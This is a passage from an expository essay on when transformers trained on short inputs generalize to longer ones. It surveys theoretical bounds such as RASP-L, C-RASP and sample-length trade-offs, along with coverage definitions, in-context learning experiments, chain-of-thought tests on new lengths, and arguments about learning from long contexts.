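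Long inputs also tend to contain several tasks, and the earlier ones can interfere with the later ones. Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, analysed a simplified form of attention that has to infer a different linear rule for each task from examples in the prompt. The model's estimate averages over the examples from every task so far, so by the tenth task only a tenth of the estimate comes from that task's examples. Adding more examples to each task reduces random error but not the bias from the other tasks. Unlike the simplified form, standard attention can give more weight to the relevant examples, so the effect is probably smaller in real models.

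## When is training on short inputs provably enough for long ones?

Models trained in the same way extend some tasks to longer inputs but not others, and problems with positions and attention do not explain the difference. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers (the attention-based models described above) to copy a string of tokens. When all the tokens in a string were different, models trained on strings of up to 40 tokens copied strings of 50 perfectly. When the strings used only two tokens, as in "a b a a b", the models failed on strings longer than those in training.

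When every token in a string is distinct, a model can copy the string by finding the last token it wrote in the original and writing the token that follows it there. This rule works at any length. If the string is made from only two tokens, each can appear many times, so the last token written doesn't identify the next one. The model then has to track its position and, when writing the 37th token, look up the 37th token of the original. That takes arithmetic with positions, and what a model learns about positions up to 40 may not hold at 50.

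### Short programs

Zhou and colleagues made this idea more precise with RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one layer of a transformer. Its programs cannot contain loops. They can compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one, but they cannot do any other arithmetic with positions. The researchers conjectured that a transformer is likely to extend a task to longer inputs under three conditions:

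- a single transformer can do the task at every length
- a short RASP-L program can do it too
- the training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it

They tested seven tasks. Models trained on short inputs also succeeded on longer ones for the four tasks with short programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most common token, sorting, and copying distinct tokens. They did not for the three tasks without short programs, which were copying repeated tokens, addition, and parity (whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones). On addition and parity, the models did no better than chance once inputs were five or more tokens longer than those in training.

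The third condition is that the training sequences vary in length. Models learned to count in a way that extended to longer sequences only if their training sequences ranged from very short up to the maximum length. When all the training sequences had the same length, the models' counting didn't extend at all.

For addition, Zhou and colleagues labelled matching digits with the same letter, so that a model could pair them up without position arithmetic. Models trained on random sums could then do longer random sums, but they failed on sums with long chains of carries, such as 381 + 619, because random sums rarely contain them. When the researchers chose training sums so that each carry-chain length was equally likely, the models could handle long chains too. The training sums were no longer than before, but they now included enough long chains.

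Changing how the model works through a task can also help. Parity has no short program if the model must answer at once, but it has one if the model writes down the running answer after each 1. With this format and matching labels, most models trained on inputs of more than 35 bits had perfect accuracy on 50-bit inputs. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports that running the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for harder problems, also improves length generalisation.

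Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, using a related language called C-RASP. C-RASP programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition. For example, to check whether a string contains "ab", a program marks each b that directly follows an a, counts the marks and tests whether there is at least one. C-RASP is now the standard formalism for such results, according to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026).

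In the theorem, the learner is given the right answers for all inputs up to length $n/2$ and chooses a transformer with a context window of $n$ that fits them and is about as simple as possible. If a C-RASP program can do the task, then once $n is large enough, the chosen transformer is right on every input up to length $n$. The preference for simplicity leaves only finitely many candidate algorithms. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, so once training includes the longest of those lengths, the learner has ruled them all out.

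Huang and colleagues tested the prediction on 17 simple languages (sets of strings that a model must recognise). They trained models on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of 101 to 150 tokens. The models succeeded on the 13 languages that have C-RASP programs and failed on the four that provably have none.

The theory also explains the trouble with copying. In the transformers the theorem covers, the amount of information that the second half of an input can use from the first half grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Copying 1,000 random bits requires all 1,000 of them, but the base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is about 10. A long enough string exceeds this limit, whatever constant multiplies the logarithm.

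### How long is long enough?

The theorem guarantees only that some training length is enough, which is little help if that length is a billion tokens. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) try to calculate the length complexity, which is the shortest training length at which the learner finds a function that is right at every length. Their learner sees every string up to the training length, with the right answers, and picks the least complex function that fits.

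Their simplest result concerns finite automata, machines that read a string one letter at a time and move between a fixed number of states. If an automaton with $c$ states can compute the true function, then training strings of up to $2c-2$ letters are enough. For ten states, the limit is 18 letters, and there are 524,287 strings of zeros and ones up to that length.

A two-state automaton can compute parity, so a learner biased toward small automata can learn it from strings of at most two letters. Transformers trained on much longer strings fail to generalize to still longer ones. The training length needed therefore depends on which solutions the learner is biased toward, as well as on the task.

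For one-layer C-RASP programs, the required training length grows at most with the square of the program's numerical precision. For two layers, it is at most the precision raised to a power that depends on the number of attention heads. For context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as matching brackets, no formula can compute a sufficient training length from the grammar's size. Such a formula would yield a procedure for deciding whether any two grammars generate the same strings, and mathematicians have proved that none exists.

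Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, derived bounds for transformers by showing that a short input can stand in for a long one. One of their test tasks depends only on the balance between zeros and ones:

$$f(x) = \sin\left(\omega\,\frac{c_0 - c_1}{c_0 + c_1}\right)$$

Here $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the numbers of zeros and ones in the input. A string with 600,000 zeros and 400,000 ones has the same answer as one with three zeros and two ones. Attention computes weighted averages, so a one-layer model's output also depends largely on the proportion of each token. If two models agree on all short strings, and every long string has a short one with nearly the same proportions, the models must nearly agree on long strings too.

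Short strings can only match proportions roughly, so a function that reacts to small changes needs longer training strings. For one-layer transformers with limited numerical precision, agreement to within $\varepsilon$ on all inputs up to length $K$ guarantees roughly the same agreement at every length. The $K$ this takes is at most a constant times the larger of two quantities:

$$\frac{|\Sigma|^6\,\Delta^7\,(L\tau)^2}{\varepsilon^2} \quad\text{and}\quad 2^{p/\gamma}$$

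The symbols have these meanings:

- $p$ is the number of bits of precision, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between the highest attention score and the next
- $L$ measures the size of the models' weights
- $\Delta$ is the number of positions after which the position signal repeats
- $|\Sigma|$ is the number of different tokens
- $\tau$ is how far back the models can treat tokens differently according to their distance

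With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the sixth power alone is $10^{30}$, so the formula is no use for estimating the length that a real language model needs. It does predict what makes a task harder, and the results of small experiments matched those predictions. On three synthetic tasks, the loss levelled off as test inputs grew. That level was lower when the training inputs were longer, and higher when $\omega$ was larger, when the pattern of positions had a longer period and, in a two-layer version, when there were more kinds of token.

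Izzo and colleagues' result also requires short and long inputs to have similar content. If inputs beyond some length use tokens that never appear in shorter ones, training only below that length can't be enough. Real long contexts pose a milder form of this problem. For example, a month of company email doesn't read like one long message.

### Sparse dependencies

Parity is also hard to extend to longer inputs because its answer depends on every token. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks in which each prediction depends on only $k$ earlier tokens. It proves that an idealised form of attention trained on short inputs also works on longer ones if $k$ does not grow with the input. The proof also requires those $k$ tokens to lie within a fixed distance of each other, and the training inputs to be at least four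 times as long as that distance.

To test the role of $k$, they hid a few special tokens in each input and asked for the parity of the bits that followed those tokens. They trained models on sequences of 20 to 50 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 500. To prepare the models for large distances, they left random gaps in the position numbers during training. Models trained with up to eight special tokens generalized almost perfectly to 500 tokens.

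The limit on distance is serious because long contexts matter most when the relevant parts are far apart. Position coupling avoids it by giving related tokens the same position number. If the task is to reverse a string of five tokens, the input tokens are numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the output tokens 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. The first input token and the last output token are at opposite ends of the sequence, but both are numbered 1, so the model treats them as neighbours. Golowich and colleagues proved that with coupling, the relevant tokens no longer need to be close together in the sequence.

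Coupling works for addition and string reversal because a programmer knows in advance which tokens belong together. In a long legal file, working out which passages belong together is most of the task. Golowich and colleagues partly address this with a version in which the model predicts the position numbers itself. They tested it on tasks where the right numbers depend on the input.

### Combining the length and number of examples

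Chen and colleagues' learner is given every short string, and Izzo and colleagues compare models that agree on all of them, but real training uses only a sample. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) proved a generalization bound that depends on both the number of training examples, $N$, and their length, $K$.

They assume that some transformer, the teacher, computes the true function. The learned model is the student. Both use fixed-precision numbers and have no position encoding, and the inputs are random strings over an alphabet of $s$ letters. The theorem covers two learners. One, like the textbook learner described earlier, returns any student that fits all the examples. The other, Guess and Check, draws parameters at random until it finds a student that fits, so it favours functions that many parameter settings produce.

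The proof uses an automaton that reads the string and tracks whether the student and teacher have disagreed. Suppose the teacher answers "yes" once a string has started with a and later had a b and then another a. The student answers "yes" as soon as a string that started with a has had a b. With an alphabet of a and b, the automaton works as follows:

1. If the first letter is b, both models answer "no" forever, and the automaton stops in a safe state.
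2. If the first letter is a, the automaton moves to a waiting state and stays there while more a's arrive.
3. When a b arrives, the models disagree, and the automaton moves to a disagreement state that it never leaves.

No one-letter string reveals the student's mistake. Of the four two-letter strings, only "ab" does. Of the 16 four-letter strings, seven do, which are all those that start with "a" except "aaaa".

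For any two fixed-precision transformers of this kind, the automaton never returns to a state it has left. Its height is the largest number of state changes it can make, which is two in this example. Henry and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the height, $C$, from the sizes of the two transformers.

If the student and teacher agree on all strings of up to $C$ letters, they agree on every string. This is because, if they disagreed on a longer string, deleting each letter that left the automaton's state unchanged would produce a string of at most $C$ letters with the same disagreement.

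A random sample may miss those revealing strings, so the next step is to calculate how often they come up. Until the automaton settles, at least one of the $s$ letters moves it to a new state, so each random letter does so with probability at least $1/s$. After $C$ moves it must have settled. The chance that it settles within $K$ letters is therefore at least

$$a_C(K) = \Pr\left[\mathrm{Bin}(K, 1/s) \ge C\right]$$

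which is the probability of at least $C$ successes in $K$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $1/s$.

Let $q$ be the probability that an endless random string ever reveals a disagreement. The student's error rate at any length is at most $q$. At least a share $a_C(K)$ of the strings that ever reveal a disagreement do so by length $K$, which makes the error rate at that length at least $a_C(K)\,q$.

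Training strings come evenly from all strings of up to $K$ letters. More than a share $(s-1)/s$ of these have exactly $K$ letters, because longer strings are so much more numerous. The error rate on the training source is therefore at least $a_C(K)\,q/\rho$, where $\rho = s/(s-1)$. The ordinary guarantee for familiar inputs keeps this error rate below $B/N$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Combining these bounds gives, for every length from $K$ upwards,

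$$\text{error} \le \frac{\rho B}{N\,a_C(K)}$$

For the learner that accepts any student that fits the examples, $B$ is essentially the textbook's $\ln|H|$ plus a term for the required confidence, and it grows with the square of the student's width. For Guess and Check, $B$ grows with the student's width times the teacher's width, so it needs fewer examples when a large model learns a simple function.

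Henry and colleagues also constructed families of functions for which the error is at least a constant times $B/(N\,a_C(K))$, for a suitable $B$. For those functions, if a smaller share of the examples is informative, the total number of examples must be proportionally larger to keep this lower bound on the error the same.

### A worked example

Suppose the alphabet has three letters, a, b and c, and the learned function is right until c has appeared ten times and wrong from then on. Then $s = 3$ and $C = 10$. The function is right on every string of nine letters or fewer. Among strings of ten letters, it is wrong only on "cccccccccc", which comes up on average once in $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ random draws. Random strings of 30 letters contain ten c's on average, and the function is wrong on 57% of them.

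Suppose that 1,000 examples would be enough if every one of them were informative. The bound then gives these requirements:

| Training length | Chance that the automaton has settled | Examples needed | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | no guarantee | – |
| 10 | 0.0017% | 59,049,000 | 590,490,000 |
| 15 | 0.85% | 118,000 | 1,760,000 |
| 20 | 9.2% | 10,900 | 218,000 |
| 30 | 57% | 1,760 | 52,800 |
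| 38 | 86% | 1,160 | 44,000 |
| 60 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 60,100 |

Below length $C$, no number of examples gives a guarantee. Just above $C$, a little extra length greatly reduces the number of examples needed. Going from ten letters to eleven cuts it from 59 million to 7.7 million. By length $sC$, which is 30 here, at least half of the strings have settled, so longer strings can at most halve the number of examples needed.

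In general, the requirement includes a factor of $s^C$ at length $C$ and at most 2 at length $sC$, so the length that needs the fewest tokens is somewhere near $sC$. In this example it is 38 letters, and anything longer wastes tokens.

Longer contexts mean fewer samples for the same compute, as Patel implied in his question to Amodei. But the theorem shows that fewer, longer examples can still be much better if the short ones rarely contain what the model has to learn. This comparison counts tokens and leaves out the extra compute that attention needs over long sequences.

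### Tests on trained models

Henry and colleagues checked the predictions on transformers with ordinary 32-bit numbers, trained with Adam, a standard optimisation method. They used three families of tasks:

- Alternating languages ask whether a string starts with a and contains at least $k$ alternating blocks of a's and b's. For $k = 3$, "aabba" qualifies and "aabb" does not.
- Alphabet languages ask whether all $k$ letters of an alphabet have appeared yet.
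- Induction tasks ask which letters have followed the current letter earlier in the string.

The model had to answer at every position, and a string counted as correct only if all the answers were right. The researchers ran each setting with ten random seeds and kept only the runs that fitted their training data perfectly. They then tested these on 2,000 new strings, which in the main comparison were five times as long as the training strings.

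Harder tasks within each family needed more and longer training strings. The trained model's size mattered much less, and bigger models sometimes did better. The bounds grow with the trained model's size, so they look too pessimistic about its effect.

The researchers varied the length and number of training strings together in three cases: alternating strings with six blocks, an alphabet of 15 letters, and induction over seven letters. In all three, longer strings greatly reduced the number needed. The combinations that reached 75% accuracy with the fewest tokens typically used fewer, longer strings. Longer strings also did best when the total number of training tokens was fixed at 8,000, 10,000 or 20,000.

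The alphabet task shows why. About three in a million random strings of length 15 contain all 15 letters of the alphabet, compared with about 80% of those of length 62. A model trained on the shorter strings would almost never see a positive example.

These experiments support the shape of the trade-off but don't test the formula's numbers. Keeping only perfect runs matches the theorem's assumptions, but it leaves some results resting on a single seed. It also excludes runs in which longer strings were too hard to fit, which would be a drawback of training on longer strings in practice.

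### How far this carries over to language models

The constants are the most obvious obstacle. Henry and colleagues give two formulas for $C$ and use the smaller value. For a model with 32 layers, 128 numbers in each query and key, 16-bit precision and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, both formulas give more than $10^{200}$ tokens. The true height could be far smaller for a particular task, but the theorem provides no way to find it. Henry and colleagues present the result as a prediction of how length and number trade off, not as a source of concrete training lengths.

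Fixed precision also rules out tasks on which real transformers generalize well to longer inputs, such as deciding whether a string has more a's than b's. C-RASP includes that task, but Henry and colleagues cite a 2026 proof that no computable length bound exists for C-RASP as a whole, so getting a formula for the bound required some restriction.

The theorem leaves out position encodings, so it doesn't cover failures from unseen rotation angles. Henry and colleagues partly make up for this by adding attention heads that see only a window of the last $W$ tokens. In a model with $\ell$ layers, the guaranteed chance of progress then falls from $1/s$ per letter to $s^{-(W\ell+1)}$ per block of letters. That chance is 1 in 343 for the induction task with seven letters, two layers and a window of one, but it is too small to be useful when the window is thousands of tokens long.

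Neither of the two learners works like real training, which adjusts parameters step by step using gradient descent. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves results for gradient descent, but only for one-layer models on a narrow kind of task. The model reads a chain of instructions such as "b = −a, c = +b" and writes out the value of each variable in turn.

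In versions of the task where exactly one operation turns any given value into any other, models trained on short chains extend to much longer ones. In versions where many operations have the same effect on a given value, attention spreads to irrelevant instructions, and the models extend only to a fixed multiple of the training length. Training such a model on its own answers can double the length it handles in each round, so ten rounds would multiply that length by 1,024. The proof covers an idealised schedule, but experiments on the same tasks also showed the gain.

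The assumption of random strings matters most for the argument about training data. In the worked example, there are about $2 \times 10^{14}$ strings of 30 letters, but 1,760 examples are enough for a guarantee at that length and all longer ones. The variety of long inputs alone therefore doesn't make them impossible to learn. Training strings have to be long enough to show every relevant behaviour, and show it often enough, but training doesn't have to include every string.

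With random letters, the relevant behaviours appear quickly because each step has at least a one-in-three chance at every letter. The theorem also allows uneven sources, but the required length then depends on how rare the steps are. Suppose a task still takes ten steps, but each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance at any token. By the same calculation, about 54% of documents of 100,000 tokens would contain all ten steps, compared with one in 70 million documents of 8,000 tokens, so collecting more of the shorter documents would be an impractical way to teach the task.

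A developer could instead write documents in which the steps occur more often. But the training and test texts would then come from different sources, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

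## How many different long contexts are there, and must training cover them all?

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{40{,}000}$ possible texts of 8,000 tokens and $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ possible texts of a million. These totals are a poor guide to how hard long texts are to learn, because there are also far too many possible short texts to sample them all, and because nearly all possible texts are gibberish that nobody will send to a model.

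Counting the ways the relevant parts of a context can be arranged is more useful. Suppose a question requires combining three facts, each in a different passage. With 10 passages, there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to place the facts. With 1,000 passages, there are 1,000 × 999 × 998 = 997,002,000, so a context a hundred times longer has over a million times as many arrangements. If each passage is 100 tokens long, covering every arrangement of the 1,000-passage context once would take about 100 trillion training tokens for this one question. With ten facts instead of three, the number of arrangements among 1,000 passages is about $10^{30}$.

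Whether these arrangements count as different cases depends on the question. If a user asks for the total of three invoices, the right answer is the same in all 997 million arrangements. If a user asks in what order three payments appear in a file, there are six possible answers, each right for about 166 million arrangements. The invoice question therefore requires one behaviour and the payment question six, however long the file is.

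For other tasks this number grows. Suppose each instruction in a conversation might modify any earlier one. Ten instructions make 45 pairs, and 1,000 make 499,500. If later instructions always override earlier ones, a single rule handles every pair. But if a user asks for brief answers and two hours later requests a summary of a contract, it takes judgement to decide whether the summary should be brief. Where each pair needs its own judgement, the number of cases grows with the square of the number of instructions.

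Even when a million arrangements require the same behaviour, a model has to learn to treat them alike. The number of arrangements does not by itself determine how much data that takes.

### Coverage by substitution

Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, give a precise definition of coverage for inputs of a fixed length. They ask which new inputs a learner could get right just by swapping parts that behaved alike in training. The definition has three steps:

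1. Two fragments are functionally $k$-equivalent if the training data contains at least $k$ pairs of inputs that differ only in having one fragment in place of the other, and the two answers agree in every such pair.
2. Two inputs are linked if swapping equivalent fragments turns one into the other. Neither has to be in the training data.
3. The $k$-coverage of the training data consists of every input that a chain of links connects to a training input.

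As a small example, suppose that each input names a person, a relation and an attribute, and that training includes these three:

| Input | Answer |
|---|---|
| Anna, mother, birthplace | Lima |
| Ben, boss, birthplace | Lima |
| Anna, mother, job | pilot |

"Anna, mother" and "Ben, boss" have the same answer in the one context they share, so they are 1-equivalent. Replacing "Ben, boss" with "Anna, mother" turns the new input "Ben, boss, job" into "Anna, mother, job", which is in the training data. The new input is therefore covered, and the learner answers "pilot".

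That is correct if Ben's boss is Anna's mother, but they may instead be two people born in the same city. If training also includes "Dora, teacher, birthplace: Lima", the learner will conclude that Dora's teacher is a pilot too. Setting $k = 2$ makes this mistake less likely, because the fragments must then match on a second attribute, such as year of birth. However, "Ben, boss, job" is then not covered until the training data supplies that second attribute. If the training data contains nothing about Farid's neighbour, no choice of $k$ covers questions about that person.

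Chang and colleagues tested how well this definition predicts what models learn. Each input was three tokens from a set of 50. One random table turned the first two tokens into a hidden intermediate token, and another turned the intermediate token and the third token into the answer. Because the tables were random, a model had no other regularities to exploit. The researchers let 70% of each table's entries appear in training, which left about 61,000 inputs for which a model could learn both steps. They trained small models with the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a sample of those inputs.

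With 5,000 training examples, 1-coverage already included every test input whose steps were both available, but one piece of evidence was not enough in practice. With 10,000 examples, the models learned inputs with more evidence much sooner than those with less. Their accuracy on inputs outside the coverage stayed at chance, about 2%, even after 50,000 passes through the data. Accuracy on the available inputs rose sharply to nearly perfect at around 20,000 examples, a third of the 61,000.

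### How much data coverage takes

For a set of $n$ tokens, Chang and colleagues prove that a learner relying on $k$-coverage can master the two-step task with roughly

$$n^{\,2.5 - 0.5/k}$$

examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent is 2 when one piece of evidence is enough, 2.25 when the learner needs two, and approaches 2.5 as $k$ grows. For $k$ of two or more, they also prove that some two-step tasks need about this many. The number of possible inputs is $n^3$, so the share that training must include gets smaller as $n$ grows.

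They also measured how the data requirement grew in practice, both for models that answered at once and for models trained to write the intermediate results first:

| Task | Possible inputs | Exponent, answering at once | Exponent, writing the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps in sequence | $n^3$ | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| Two parallel steps, then one that combines them | $n^4$ | 2.43 | – |
| Three steps in sequence | $n^4$ | 2.58 | 1.76 |
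| Five steps in sequence | $n^6$ | – | 1.80 |

With ten times as many tokens, the two-step task has 1,000 times as many inputs but requires only about 180 times as many training examples. For the three-step task, the same increase gives 10,000 times as many inputs and requires about 380 times as many examples. Adding parameters didn't slow the growth in required examples. On the two-step task, the exponent for that growth was 2.13 for a model with 68 million parameters and 2.28 for one with 1.5 billion.

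These results count against the claim that training must sample most long contexts. They give some support to the weaker claim that questions that require connecting more parts of a text need more training data. But writing out the steps removed most of the need for extra data, and current models routinely reason in writing before they answer.

In the two-step task, the second token affects the answer only through the hidden intermediate result. Chang and colleagues also tested a harder version, in which the second token feeds directly into the final step as well. Two fragments with the same intermediate result are then interchangeable only if they also share the second token, so each piece of evidence supports far fewer swaps. Models failed to master this version even with 50,000 of the 61,000 available inputs. Increasing the model size to 1.5 billion parameters made little difference, and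 writing out the intermediate result helped but didn't solve the problem. After 36,000 passes through the data, a model reached 96%, but it still represented the same intermediate result differently depending on the second token.

Long documents often have this structure. For example, a definition on page 2 of a contract may determine both which payments are due and how to calculate the penalty for missing one. If models relied only on substitution, they would need much more training data to handle such documents than the documents' length suggests.

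Models can also generalise in ways that this kind of coverage doesn't account for. Chang and colleagues mention that a model can learn a general property of an operation, such as that one of its inputs never matters, or reuse the same operation in different places. Both are useful in long contexts, where a model has to ignore irrelevant passages and find a fact in passage 900 the same way as in passage 17. The random tables were designed to exclude both. The definition of coverage also doesn't link inputs of different lengths, so it can't explain why Zhou and colleagues' models could sort longer lists than any in their training data. Coverage therefore describes well what substitution alone can achieve, but language models can learn things it doesn't cover.

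### Coverage as the probability of good answers

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Coverage Principle*, use the word for something else, the probability that a trained model gives to good answers. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ in the source of the training data, and $\hat\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives it. Their coverage profile is

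$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

with $y$ drawn from the training source. It is the share of responses that the model makes at least $N$ times too rare, so lower is better. If the source gives some proof a probability of 10% and the model gives it 1%, the ratio is 10. The proof then counts as missed for $N = 4$ but not for $N = 16$. The measure matters when a developer samples many answers and keeps the best, because an answer that is ten times too rare takes about ten times as many samples to turn up.

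Chen and colleagues prove that next-token prediction can achieve good coverage in this sense at a rate that doesn't explicitly depend on response length. This guarantee doesn't extend to the model's total loss over a response. They also trained models on a graph reasoning task with lengths of 8, 16 and 24. The total gap between the model's probabilities and the source's grew in proportion to length, but final coverage at $N = 16$ was about the same for all three lengths. The result depends somewhat on the training method. In a simplified model, ordinary gradient descent had worse coverage on longer sequences, and rescaling the gradients fixed this.

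This is encouraging for long outputs, though a length of 24 is very short. But Chen and colleagues assume that the training source already gives good responses to the task reasonably often. If training contains few long contexts of some kind, their theorem gives no reason to expect good answers on them. A model can have good coverage in Chen and colleagues' sense even if its training data has poor coverage in Chang and colleagues' sense.

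### Learning a new task from the context

Language models can often learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. This is called in-context learning. If it worked for every task, training wouldn't need to cover every kind of long context, because the model could learn what to do from the context itself. Several experiments have tested whether it works on tasks that aren't in the training data.

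In an early experiment, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on sequences of numbers instead of text (*Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*). Each sequence listed inputs to a function and their outputs, and the model had to predict the output for a new input. The functions came from a mixture of families, such as straight lines and sine waves.

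The model was very good at identifying which family a new function came from. In one test, half of the training functions depended on all 20 input numbers and half on only two. After 16 examples of a new function, the model did about as well as models trained on the right family alone. But a model trained on lines and sine waves made erratic predictions for weighted sums of the two, unless one component dominated, in which case it made reasonable predictions from that family. It also failed on sine waves with frequencies so extreme that only about 100 of the billion training sequences contained them.

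Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained GPT-2 models, each on one of three families of functions (linear functions, quadratic functions or small neural networks), and tested every model on all three. Given enough examples from an unfamiliar family, a model predicted about as well as a function from its own training family fitted to those examples. For instance, a model trained on linear functions fitted something like the best straight line to a curve. Training on more functions from the same family did not improve predictions on new families.

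A model can classify reviews correctly when the examples in its context call the positive ones "foo" and the negative ones "bar", a pairing it has probably never seen. People sometimes cite this as evidence that models learn new tasks in context. Wang and colleagues built a numerical version of this test. Training on more labels made models better at using labels they had never seen, as long as the rule that assigned them was linear, as in training. When the rule was quadratic, the extra labels didn't help. The models had learned to copy a label from a similar example, but they needed a familiar rule to tell which examples were similar.

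They also tested Llama-3 8B, which Meta trained on ordinary text. They took the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model and used a random linear rule to assign each list one of ten labels. Even with hundreds of examples, accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing. The model did much better when the same pairs repeated, so that it only had to look up an earlier answer. This is some evidence that the limits found in small models also apply to a real language model. But the random rule matches no category that people use, so the test is far from anything a user would ask for.

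de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, ran a much larger test on four language models, including GPT-4o. The nine tasks included checking whether a string has an even number of zeros, whether a path through a maze is valid and whether one string is another reversed. They used artificial symbols, so the models had to rely mostly on the examples in the prompt. There were up to 100 of these, and the main results cover 1.89 million predictions per model.

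Average accuracy rose with more examples and peaked at 50 to 100, far more than the handful people usually supply. With that many, the order of the examples and the balance of labels mattered little, and so did replacing the words of the instructions with random ones. But accuracy fell as the distribution of the test inputs moved further from that of the examples. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning were among the most sensitive to this shift. Average accuracy on closely related tasks differed by as much as 31%. On half of the tasks, conventional methods such as decision trees did better than the language models' average.

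De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a real form of learning but not a robust one. Robustness here means succeeding on test inputs from any distribution, which is a strict standard, since the usual guarantee covers only inputs like the training examples. The four models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and none was trained to reason at length before answering, so the results are better evidence of a weakness in that generation than in current models.

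### Written reasoning on new tasks and lengths

If models can break an unfamiliar problem into familiar steps, training has to cover only the steps. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* with two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping around after Z, and the other moves the first letter to the end. The first turns APPL into NCCY, and the second then turns NCCY into CCYN. The researchers trained models to write the intermediate string and then the answer.

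The models got every chain exactly right when the combination of operations had appeared in training. When they were trained on every pair except moving the first letter twice, they got only 0.01% of the chains for that pair right. They always wrote the correct intermediate string but nearly always gave the wrong answer. In similar tests that replaced the alphabet shift with reversing the string, they got 7% and 9% right, so the near-zero result depends partly on the operations.

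Similarly, models trained only on four-letter strings produced no exactly correct reasoning chains for strings of three or five letters. They tended to add or drop letters to make their reasoning the length they had seen in training.

Zhao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that step-by-step reasoning depends on the training distribution. They also prove an upper bound on error, much like Mansour and colleagues' simplest one. But an upper bound doesn't show that error must be high, so the evidence that the models failed comes only from the experiments.

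The experiments are also a severe test, because with one training length, nothing in the data distinguishes a rule for all strings from a rule for four-letter strings. Zhou and colleagues' counting models also needed training sequences of varied lengths. Zhao and colleagues' models handled the missing combination of operations well after fine-tuning on data that included it, even though only about 0.015% of that data was new. If long contexts behave similarly, training may need only a few examples of each kind of task instead of a large sample of each, but it would still need to include the right kinds.

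### Do these small models represent large ones?

These results may not apply to large language models, because most of the models tested were small, trained from scratch and limited to one narrow task. Large language models have seen an enormous variety of text and might generalise in ways that the tested models can't.

The researchers checked part of this by varying model size. Chang and colleagues' results held up to 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues saw similar failures in models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. But a 3-billion-parameter model trained only on shifted letters has had no more training on other tasks than a tiny one, so scaling up does almost nothing about the more important difference, the breadth of the training data. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 14B on their letter tasks, and the failures followed the same pattern. That is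 better evidence, though fine-tuning on a narrow task could itself have narrowed how those models handled it.

Yadlowsky and colleagues were cautious about applying their results to language. They tried to train a version that worked with tokens, as language models do, but could not get it to learn. They also noted that it is unclear what would count as a family of tasks, or a mixture of two, in natural language. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) studied in-context learning in Pythia, a set of open models of different sizes trained on web-scale text. Different aspects of this ability developed differently with model size and further training, so one small model is a poor guide to what larger ones can do.

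I don't expect the narrow experiments to show where a frontier model fails on short inputs, because a new short task is often similar to something in the model's training data.

Long contexts may be different because long training examples are few and of limited kinds. A frontier model's long-context training data is therefore closer to the narrow data used to train these small models.

### Can a model learn on the job from a long context?

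In a question to Amodei, Patel raised the possibility that a model could learn a job from a long enough context. Some sceptics argue that no amount of training on long records would make this possible, because imitating learners can't give a model the ability to keep learning.

One argument starts from a program that learns a video game by trial and error. The program begins with random parameters and changes them over millions of steps until it plays expertly. A developer could train a transformer to predict the program's moves throughout this process, then freeze the transformer's parameters. The frozen transformer may imitate a beginner or an expert convincingly. But to keep improving as the program would, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of parameter updates using only the temporary numbers it computes while reading its context.

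An ideal imitator that searched through every possible program would eventually find the learning program, but a transformer can choose only among computations that fit into its layers. The sceptics think that none of these closely approximates a long learning process in which each stage builds on the one before, and that finding one that did would take far too much compute.

One example is a model whose training data contains no linear algebra. A developer puts a textbook on the subject into the context and asks questions that go beyond it. To understand eigenvectors, the model must first understand matrices and matrix multiplication, but it has a fixed number of layers in which to build up these ideas before it produces a token. It can write notes, but the argument is that these are just more text about concepts it doesn't understand, and it has to interpret them afresh for every token.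 A human student avoids this problem because months of study change the student's brain.

The best reply is that writing removes the fixed limit on the number of steps. Each token a model writes carries some of the results from its last layer back to its first, so a long chain of reasoning can involve far more successive steps than the model has layers. A model could work out what a matrix does, write an explanation that its early layers can use quickly, and build on it later. The keys and values it stores for that passage would then partly substitute for changed parameters. Imitating human text might not teach a model to write such notes, but reinforcement learning on long tasks could, because it rewards whatever the model learns along the way.

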